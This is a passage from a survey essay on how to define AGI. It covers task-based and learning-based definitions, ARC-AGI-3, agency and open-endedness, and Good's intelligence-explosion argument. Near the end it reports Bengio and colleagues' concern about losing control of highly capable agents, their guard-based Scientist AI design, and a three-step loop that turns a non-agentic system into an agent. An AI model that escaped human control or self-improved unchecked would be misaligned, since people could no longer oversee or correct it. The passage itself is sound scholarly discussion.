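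Epoch AI, which published Brand and Burnham's review, tried to get closer to a whole job by testing models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background themselves. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) then tested six models, including newer versions of both, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI is a single organisation with an unusual kind of work, but the result supports Brand and Burnham's warning.

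Researchers who use paid work to define the range must also choose which work to include. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* against selecting tasks by a sector's share of the economy, because the most advanced AI will first earn money in a few areas such as chip design and finance. The best model scores only 12% on their benchmark, which deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. These omissions make sense for tracking the most advanced AI, but less sense for measuring generality, because work in those sectors is also cognitive.

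Hendrycks and colleagues object to all economic measures, pointing out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. That is a good argument against defining AGI by revenue, but a weaker one against the Charter's definition, since an iPhone doesn't do most people's jobs. The better objection to that definition is that it leaves out unpaid thinking, such as working out why a friend is upset.

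### Physical, social and human-only tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the body. Google DeepMind's list separates the two less clearly, since it includes motor movements under generation. Mental and physical abilities have also become harder to separate because language models now control robots. Playground, a company that ranks robot-control systems, puts two language models at the top of its index in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed only for robots.

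Playground also found that, across five benchmarks, the share of tasks the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months, although most tasks on real robots remained unsolved. So some apparently bodily skills may partly be thinking that a general model can do. If so, a definition could include deciding how to move a knife without requiring a hand to hold it.

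Social tasks depend on thinking, but the lists classify them differently. Google DeepMind makes social cognition one of its ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues divide it among several abilities, putting empathy under general knowledge and facial expressions under visual processing. Understanding other people's beliefs is worth two of their hundred points, and GPT-5 got both. But recognising that a shopper doesn't know her crisps are mouldy is much easier than calming her down when she returns them. A written question can test that recognition, but testing the ability to calm her requires a conversation with an angry person.

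Some tasks matter only because a human does them. A program can write a moving apology, but the person who was wronged may want one from whoever wronged her. Chess fans still watch human champions, although programs play better. If the scoring rule requires a human, no machine can meet an "every task" definition, however capable it is. A more sensible rule would score only the part that a machine could do, such as the wording of the apology.

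### No entry for research

*A Definition of AGI* lists ten abilities, but scientific research is not one of them. The science items under general knowledge test established facts, such as the shape of a molecule, and the mathematics items have known answers. A researcher also has to choose a question worth asking, design an experiment and decide what to do when it fails. Reasoning and planning contribute to this, but no item requires a system to discover anything.

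Leaving out research fits the human standard, since most well-educated adults can't do it. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development by itself and produce markedly more advanced systems. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. By their definition, one system could score 100% and still be unable to improve on its own design, and another could design a better successor despite scoring zero for long-term memory.

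## Is generality about doing tasks or learning them?

Any fixed list of tasks goes out of date. A list from 1985 would have left out moderating an online forum, but many people later learned to do it within a few weeks. Some authors therefore define intelligence by how well a system learns or adapts, rather than by a list of required skills.

Both kinds of definition fit the schema if *P*(*s*, *t*) is the system's performance after a fixed amount of practice. A definition based on doing tasks allows no practice, while one based on learning them allows some and usually gives more credit to systems that need less. The AI system that needed ten rounds to learn a family's card game would not meet the first kind of definition but could meet the second.

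The same question arises for humans. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but can't do much yet, is as intelligent as an adult. They favor learning, and conclude that intelligence seems to be the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses whether tossing two 50-cent coins will give 0, 1 or 2 heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. Guessing 1 every round is best if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good player notices and changes the guess. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal,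 so it has to work them out from the rewards, as a dog learns a trick from treats.

The formal definition adds up the agent's success in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over all μ in *E*

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including ones that involve chance, and μ is one of them.
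- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments where this total is at most 1.
- *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

The weights are there partly because the infinitely many environments in *E* can't all count equally. They also reward agents for following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but an agent that preferred such explanations would do badly in most simple environments.

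Suppose the only two environments were a game with biased coins, which takes 5 bits to describe, and chess, which takes 12. (A real description of chess would be much longer.) There are two agents, a simple learner and a chess program.

| Environment | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coins | 1/32 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 1/4096 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
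| Υ | | 0.0250 | 0.0033 |

The learner scores more than seven times as high, although it is terrible at chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which actions brought rewards and mostly repeats the best ones.

The universal intelligence measure does not specify a human-level score. One could define AGI as a system that scores at least as high as a person, but nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter suggest that a person might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

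### Why nobody can calculate the score

The sum has infinitely many terms, and nobody can calculate its weights exactly. Showing that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the measure into a practical test by approximating it. They call it "only asymptotically computable", meaning that an estimate can keep improving without anyone knowing how far off it still is. The original paper had suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments and counting a program's running time as part of its complexity, which makes the complexity computable.

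The score also depends on the reference machine, meaning the computer or programming language used to write the descriptions. Suppose a different language has chess built in, so that chess takes 2 bits and the coin game takes 9. The weights are now 1/4 and 1/512. The chess program scores 0.225 and the learner 0.027, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledge this problem. Changing the language changes the length of any description by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. They expect the choice among simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they had no elegant way to pick one. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, notes that for any agent, some choice of machine can make it optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective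 on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, there is little reason to prefer these weights to any others. Universal intelligence is therefore more useful for thinking about what generality could mean than for deciding whether a particular system has it.

### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

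The AI researcher François Chollet wanted a measure of intelligence that could guide practical work. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill is not evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, ordinary players had found strategies that beat it reliably.

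Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. Simplified, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that the system might receive, and gives no credit for those that leave it short of a required level of skill. The last three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough:

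- Priors are the part of that program that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that training provides and that is new to the system. Ten more examples of something it has already grasped add nothing.
- Generalisation difficulty is the part that is still missing if one combines the untrained system with the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. If that program also works in the test, the difficulty is zero.

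Imagine two systems that become equally good at a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The first starts with 100 of those bits, gets 300 from training and has to work out the remaining 600, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second starts with 700, gets 100 from training and has to work out the remaining 200, so its ratio is 0.2 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.25. By this measure, the first system showed six times as much intelligence in reaching the same skill.

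The formula uses the same kind of complexity as universal intelligence, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. The main difference is the range of tasks. Chollet thinks an absolute scale for all possible minds makes no sense, and that for now researchers can meaningfully measure intelligence only over tasks that matter to people.

Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence is only that. An elderly judge may take longer than a student to learn a new card game and still be much better at deciding a hard case. Chollet would call her judgement a skill, the product of earlier intelligence, which is consistent with his definition, but a litigant would still prefer her to the student.

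### From ARC to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet put his ideas into practice in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. In one puzzle, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and has three tries to draw the matching second grid exactly.

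The design controls each term in the formula. Priors are limited to knowledge that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. The puzzles use no language or cultural symbols. Experience is limited to the few examples given. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 of them private so that developers could not prepare for them.

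ARC remained difficult for AI systems for several years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search, and that the best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. Language models that reason step by step then made rapid progress on ARC and on a harder second version. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, suspects that practice on similar puzzles explains part of this progress. A developer can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, solve them, and train on the correct solutions. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which is ARC's own numbering, although nobody had mentioned that numbering to it. The model had almost certainly seen ARC puzzles in training, but this does not show how much they raised its score.

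The third version, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games to test whether systems can explore and set goals in addition to inferring rules. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and here it measures efficiency in moves. To score a level, it divides the human number of moves by the system's and squares the result. If people need 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, since a player can sometimes get through the first one by luck.

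The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two out of ten members of the public finished each one. The human move count is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes everyone who got stuck. A typical adult would therefore probably score well below 100%. The scoring also favors machines because it counts moves but not thinking time, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without lowering its score.

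In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers connected it to a program containing strategies that people had worked out. In another game, the score stayed at 0% with the same program. The official ranking excludes such aids. This makes sense if generality means learning tasks, because the people who wrote the strategies did some of the learning. If generality means doing tasks, there is no reason to exclude the aids, since the test is of the whole system and a parking appeal is no worse because a model used good tools to write it.

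### Adapting with limited resources

In 1995, AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources", as quoted by Legg and Hutter. They think this condition is either unnecessary or wrong. There is no need to mention limited resources if every real system has them, and it would be odd to deny that machines were intelligent if someone built vastly more powerful computers. They also argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

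The rat is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence is ability divided by brain size, but Wang's condition can serve a different purpose, because a limit like the one in the schema rules out brute-force search. Legg and Hutter themselves point out that a system with enough time could solve many problems by trying a vast number of solutions, which takes very little intelligence.

Bennett builds on Wang's definition. He measures adaptability by the tasks a system can complete and the data and energy it needs, considering its software, hardware and surroundings together. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This avoids weighting the tasks, but it often can't rank two systems. People and current AI systems can each do things the other can't, so neither is more adaptable by this measure.

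Bennett defines an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It must be able to decide what is worth investigating, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. This standard is much higher than matching a typical adult. It also requires agency, which a definition based on answering questions does not.

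### Are people general?

Definitions based on learning usually treat people as the model of a general learner. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, denies that people are general learners. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he said so on a podcast in December 2025. He argues that people seem general to themselves because they can only consider problems they can imagine (Fast Company, 2025). In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says he does not doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, and objects only to calling this "general".

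His favourite example is chess, where a $30 gadget can beat most people. In February 2026 he and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution made people very good at what kept their ancestors alive, such as walking and recognising objects, and these abilities seem easy because we are specialised for them.

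Chess is a weak example, though, because it concerns skill rather than breadth. Carlsen could also learn draughts, which the gadget could not do. LeCun gives a better example in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If a device shuffled their signals in a fixed way, the brain would get exactly the same information, but he argues that people could not learn to see properly, because the brain relies on neighbouring signals coming from neighbouring points. Chollet points out that people are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but that at finding the longest route they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point.

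Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that people are not good at everything, but that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. His reason was that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. He also found it remarkable that people invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

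The argument from Turing machines is too broad. It would also count a $30 chess gadget as general, because the gadget's chip could run any program with enough time and memory, and nobody thinks the gadget is general. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly reply that what matters is what people can learn with their limited time, memory and attention. Hassabis's other argument is much better. People can learn linear algebra even though it did not help anyone survive on the savannah. Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is specialised, but he also finds it striking how far it reaches beyond the tasks that shaped it.

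LeCun and Hassabis disagree less here than their tone suggests. They agree that people can learn far more than their ancestors needed to and far less than everything conceivable. They disagree about whether to call this "general", but the answer makes no difference to a definition that compares machines with people.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue on mathematical grounds that definitions requiring true generality "fall prey" to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

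The theorem is about searching a finite set of options, where each option gets a score from a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any way of assigning those scores. An algorithm tries options one at a time, without repeats, and can use the scores it has seen to choose the next. If every possible problem counts equally, all algorithms, including random guessing, do equally well on average after the same number of tries.

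An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either contains a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box a player opens first, it contains a coin in four of the eight. If it does, the second box contains a coin in two of those four, so seeing the first box doesn't help the player predict the second.

Now suppose that a box with a coin is always next to another box with a coin. This leaves four arrangements: no coins, coins in the first two boxes, coins in the last two, and coins in all three. The middle box contains a coin in three of these, and each outer box in two. A player who opens the middle box first now does better, and the theorem no longer applies, because the problems have a pattern.

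If all problems count equally, most of those counted have no pattern. Twenty boxes with two possible states each have 1,048,576 arrangements, but there are only 1,023 descriptions shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one arrangement in a thousand can have one. The world is more regular than this, since objects tend to stay where they are and a language has the same grammar today as yesterday. Chollet makes this point when he states the theorem, and Legg and Hutter use it to defend universal intelligence, a measure that gives simple environments more weight.

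The theorem shows that a learner has to assume something about the world and can be general only relative to some range of problems. Hassabis accepts that any finite system needs some specialisation. Chollet goes further and regards people's built-in assumptions as the reason they learn so fast. The theorem does not rule out a system that learns most human tasks well, or even one that beats every specialist. It also gives specialists no advantage, since over all possible problems they do no better than anyone else.

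Goldfeder and colleagues also argue, without relying on the theorem, that a specialist should outperform a general system, because a system that divides limited energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This would be right if every task had to be learned separately, but a lawyer who learns to read contracts does not have to learn to read again for recipes. They accept that related tasks can help each other, and warn that unrelated ones can interfere. They cite models that send each query to a specialised part of the network as evidence that specialisation works better, but such a model is still general to a user, who can ask it about both tax and cooking.

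### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new tasks. They don't settle what makes a task useful, but mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria.

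This goal is more demanding than most definitions of AGI because it requires systems to exceed people, not just match them, on "any task", including tasks beyond human ability. It is less demanding in that systems need not have these skills at the start. A system that cannot do most jobs today could therefore qualify, provided it could learn them.

Speed of learning is hard to apply as a measure because it depends on where the system starts, what level it has to reach, and whether we count examples, hours or energy. A model that has practised thousands of similar games will seem to learn the next one instantly, which is why Chollet included priors and experience in his formula. Goldfeder and colleagues regard speed of learning as a clear metric and prefer it to an ever-growing set of performance tests. They also reject Chollet's view that progress should be measured against human intelligence,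 although their own definition needs a human score for the system to exceed.

### Testing an endless set of tasks

A definition based on learning can cover tasks that don't exist yet, because nobody has to list them. But the test must use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and a task is no longer new once either has seen it. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps 110 of its 135 games private. It found with earlier versions of its benchmark that keeping puzzles private is not enough if they closely resemble the public ones.

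Testing whether a system can learn new tasks also requires deciding where those tasks come from. Majumdar argues that a claim of AGI has no definite meaning without a specified distribution of tasks, and this applies to learning tasks as well as doing them. ARC's games on coloured grids can be new every time and still all be of one kind. A system that masters each of them in minutes might be unable to learn Portuguese, and ARC could not reveal this because it deliberately avoids language.

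Even a good source of tasks provides only a sample, so no number of passes can show that a system could learn every task. A system that can't learn 1% of the tasks that testers might choose still has a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 random ones, and a 5% chance of passing a test of 300.

Most human skills also take much longer to learn than a test usually lasts. The games in ARC-AGI-3 take people about 20 minutes at most, while learning to be a solicitor takes years and depends on remembering last month's mistakes. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. It could learn a card game during a conversation and get full credit on a test that ended with the conversation, but it would have to learn the game again the next day.

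## Does AGI have to act on its own?

A system could do or learn every task on a list and still do nothing until somebody gave it the next one. Suppose a bakery owner has an AI adviser that answers any question, such as how to price a loaf or what to write to the landlord, as well as the best human expert, but does nothing between questions. Another bakery owner goes away for a month and leaves an AI manager in charge of everything except the baking. It orders flour, pays the staff, and finds a new supplier when the old one goes bankrupt. It sets prices too low and writes clumsy letters, but the bakery is still open when the owner comes back.

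The adviser has more ability at almost any task that can be posed as a question, while the manager has more agency. Neither necessarily has open-endedness, the ability to keep taking on or producing new tasks that nobody specified in advance. The manager might repeat the same monthly routine indefinitely, whereas a human owner might start a delivery service, notice that the van is idle in the afternoons, and use it to start a removals firm.

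### Definitions that require agency

OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a system to be "highly autonomous", which excludes a system that only gives advice, however good its answers are. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023), which credits Voss with coining the term jointly with Goertzel and Legg, is less strict. It defines AGI as "(semi-)autonomous, adaptive computer systems" with the general cognitive abilities typical of humans. The brackets around "semi-" leave open how much autonomy a system needs.

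Voss and Jovanović think narrow AI neglected agency because the programmer supplied the intelligence. If a person chooses the goal and works out how to reach it, the program has little left to decide. But they do not think an agent needs a capable body. Their "Helen-Hawking model", named after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, is a system with human-level thinking that could act through a screen, keyboard and mouse. The bakery manager would need little more than these tools.

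Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, builds agency into the name. He reads A-G-I as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts. His examples show how they come apart:

- Self-driving cars have strong autonomy but not strong generality.
- AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has strong intelligence but not strong generality.
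- GPT-4 has strong generality but neither of the other two.

Aguirre chose this definition because he wants to regulate AGI. He argues that people are so effective because they combine all three properties, and that AI systems that did the same would let companies replace people entirely. Under his proposal, developers of such systems would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. Developers of "passive" systems, which can hardly act without a person, would face ordinary liability.

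His test for autonomy also covers systems that somebody can easily modify to carry out long tasks. The adviser might therefore count as autonomous if a simple program could turn its answers into actions.

### Definitions that leave agency out

Sarma and colleagues base their definition on measurable task performance and explicitly not on "autonomous goal-pursuit". *Levels of AGI* likewise puts autonomy on a separate scale.

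One advantage of leaving agency out of a definition of AGI is that nobody has to define agency. *Defining AI Agents* finds no standard definition of an AI agent. It contrasts OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" with Anthropic's description of them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that pays a bakery's invoices by following a fixed script might be an agent by OpenAI's wording, since it completes the task, but not by Anthropic's, since no language model decides the steps.

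Agency also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction or control.
- **Efficacy** is how much the agent can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter. Moving pieces in a simulated game counts for less than influencing people, which counts for less than moving physical objects.
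- **Goal complexity** runs from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the agent has to balance and put in order. At the top of the scale, the agent also generates its own goals.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks and roles in which the agent works well.

They scored four systems, including Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
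|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 in every column except generality, but none of the columns directly measures skill. AlphaGo beat the best human players but scores 1 for efficacy, because it can change only a game of Go. Goal complexity comes closest to measuring skill, since Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude a higher score than ChatGPT-3.5 because Claude reasons better.

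The scores apply to a whole system in a particular setting. An AI financial adviser that only recommends trades has less efficacy than one that can execute them, even if both use the same model. A definition of AGI that includes agency therefore has to specify which tools and permissions the system gets.

### Why longer tasks need agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that the time people need for a task is a rough measure of its goal's complexity. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had already defined AGI in terms of human working time. He calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each. A one-second AGI would be good at recognising objects and answering trivia questions, and a one-hour AGI would be good at sitting exams and giving legal opinions. A one-month AGI could supervise large projects or found a company. Ngo thinks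 a one-year AGI could do basically everything, because people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts.

In the schema, *t* limits the time people have when they set the human standard *h*, but not the machine's time. The evaluation organisation METR measures something similar with its time horizons, mostly for software tasks.

The definition of *t*-AGI does not mention agency, but agency becomes hard to avoid as *t* grows. A task that takes an expert one second usually comes with all the necessary information. An AI managing a bakery for a month cannot be told at the start everything it will need to know, because some of it depends on events that have not happened yet, such as a supplier going bankrupt. The AI has to act, see what happens, and change its plans.

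Small chances of error also add up. Suppose the month involves 200 decisions, and an uncorrected mistake in any of them would ruin the business. A system that gets each decision right 99% of the time and never checks its work has a 13% chance of getting through the month. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes in time, its chance rises to 82%. If a person has to find the mistakes, the system is no longer doing the job with little supervision.

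A task's length is only a rough guide to how much agency it needs, however. Summarising a 10,000-page archive might take a person a month, but a system could do it in hundreds of separate pieces without much agency. Calming an angry customer takes ten minutes but needs more agency, because what to say next depends on how she reacts to each sentence. Tasks need agency when they involve responding to events, which long tasks usually do.

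### Is open-endedness essential?

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) go beyond agency. They argue that any system that is superhuman across a wide range of tasks must also be open-ended, and they define the term precisely.

A system produces a series of things, which could be aircraft designs, proofs or recipes. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

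- **Novelty:** for any *t* and any later item *T*, there is an item *T*′ further on with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come.
- **Learnability:** if *t* < *t*′ < *T*, then ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*). Seeing more items always makes a later one easier to predict.

Suppose an apprentice has studied ten of a baker's recipes. She predicts the eleventh with an error of 2 and the fiftieth with an error of 8, so the recipes are getting more novel. Once she has studied forty, her error for the fiftieth falls to 3, so the recipes are also learnable.

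A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because the observer soon learns everything there is to know about static. If the television instead keeps switching to unrelated patterns, it fails the learnability condition, because the earlier patterns don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse, which could not learn from them, or for an alien who already knew them all.

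By this definition, AlphaGo was open-ended but narrow. During training it kept producing new versions that surprised expert players and that people could learn from. Hughes and colleagues judged that the language models of 2024 were general but not open-ended, because the models learned from a fixed dataset and an observer who had mastered that data would eventually stop being surprised. They accepted that retraining on new data and the material users put in prompts both complicate this judgement.

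They argue that people acquire new knowledge through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses people must be able to do this too. They doubt that it could learn this from a fixed collection of human writing, since people seldom record the whole process of discovery. They expect it to need something like the scientific method, proposing ideas, testing them and building on the results.

This is convincing if making discoveries is one of the tasks, but less so for a system that is superhuman at every task people do today and never finds new ones. The learnability condition is also a problem, because a superintelligence might make discoveries that no human could follow. Hughes and colleagues say that such a system would no longer be open-ended for human observers. They have good safety reasons to want people to keep up, but this does not show that people could keep up with every superhuman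 system.

The argument is about systems that surpass people. No individual produces an endless stream of inventions, so a system does not need to do so to match a typical adult. To match the best scientists, it would have to make some discoveries, but only a finite number.

Open-endedness does not require agency either. Hughes and colleagues count biological evolution as open-ended, and evolution has produced new species for billions of years without a plan.

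### Scientist AI and ability without agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that people could lose control of highly capable agents. It proposes building a "Scientist AI" that, somewhat like the bakery's adviser, would explain the world without pursuing goals in it.

They divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can't move, may be very intelligent but has almost no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very few affordances and no goals.

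It would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that could explain the data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine would then answer questions by combining the theories' predictions. Suppose the bakery's owner asks whether a higher price would lose her a tenth of her customers, and the world model has two theories. One has a weight of 0.7 and puts the chance at 20%, and the other has a weight of 0.3 and puts it at 60%. The answer is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60% = 32%. The system would give this figure whether or not it pleased her, because its training rewards only accurate probabilities.

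Bengio and colleagues argue that a system without agency, which they call Scientist AI, could propose hypotheses and help design experiments, so a good deal of scientific thinking may not need agency. But Scientist AI is a research plan, and researchers have tried the methods for generating theories only on small, specialised problems.

Bengio and colleagues also concede that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute". And they warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeating three steps:

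1. Ask what an agent with a certain goal would do next.
2. Carry out the answer.
3. Add the result to the next question.

The Scientist AI proposal includes a second copy of the system as a guard, which would block answers that seemed too likely to cause harm. The guard might make Scientist AI safe to use, but would not enable it to do tasks that need an agent.

### Does "every cognitive task" include acting?

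Managing a project depends on thinking, so it is a cognitive task, but it consists largely of acting. If the bakery is having its kitchen rebuilt, Scientist AI could correctly predict that the plumber will be late and delay the electrician, but the project manager's job is to do something about it. If the task is scored on whether the kitchen was ready on time, a system that never contacts the plumber gets no credit for its prediction.

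Even if only the decision to call the plumber is cognitive and a person could make the call, someone has to notice when to ask the system what to do. Noticing is part of the thinking, so if a person does it, the system has had help with the task. If a simple program asks "What now?" every ten minutes and sends the resulting messages, no person has to help, but the system under test then includes that program and is an agent.

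Taken literally, "every cognitive task" implies agency, even if the human standard is a typical adult, since typical adults organise family reunions and move house.

This requires fairly modest agency. The system has to be able to pursue a goal for weeks, but someone else can choose the goal, and the system does not have to do anything until asked. It also does not have to be allowed to act in ordinary use. If a company built a system that could manage a project but let customers use it only for questions, the system would still have the ability to manage one.

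Being able to do "most cognitive tasks" does not imply agency if the phrase means most kinds of question that people can answer. Being able to do "most economically valuable work" probably does imply agency, because so much paid work consists of carrying tasks through to completion. If so, the words "highly autonomous" add little to OpenAI's definition, and Sarma and colleagues' definition requires a good deal of agency even though they chose not to base it on pursuing goals autonomously.

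## What changes when AI research is one of the tasks?

An AI system that does AI research well produces better AI systems, possibly including its own successor. No other cognitive task has this effect so directly, so adding AI research to a definition of AGI changes more than adding, say, tax law. The Dartmouth proposal raised self-improvement in 1955 but didn't work out where it might lead.

### Good's argument

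In 1965 Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that would easily outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of thinking. He called it ultraintelligent, and today most people would call it a superintelligence. His argument takes only a few lines and has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
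2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, although Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

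A machine that designs better machines than people do might still be unable to design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, addresses this by supposing that people designed the first such machine. Its design is then no better than the best people can produce, so if it can improve on their best, it can design a machine better than itself. This argument works if being better at design means producing better designs, but not if it only means producing equally good ones sooner.

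Good's definition also compares the machine with individuals, but teams design computers, so the machine might still be worse at designing them than the team that built it. Even if every machine could design a better one, the improvements might get smaller each time. *Against the singularity hypothesis* separates the claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate from the claim that this growth will cause a discontinuity in human history, and Good's definition guarantees neither.

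Good did not expect machines to stay at the human level for long. In 1962 the scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be a waste of money, but he guessed, without giving an argument for the figure, that one costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

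He was less sure that the result would be good for people. He thought the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He suggested it might be worth a million times as much as the economist John Maynard Keynes, or "a megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

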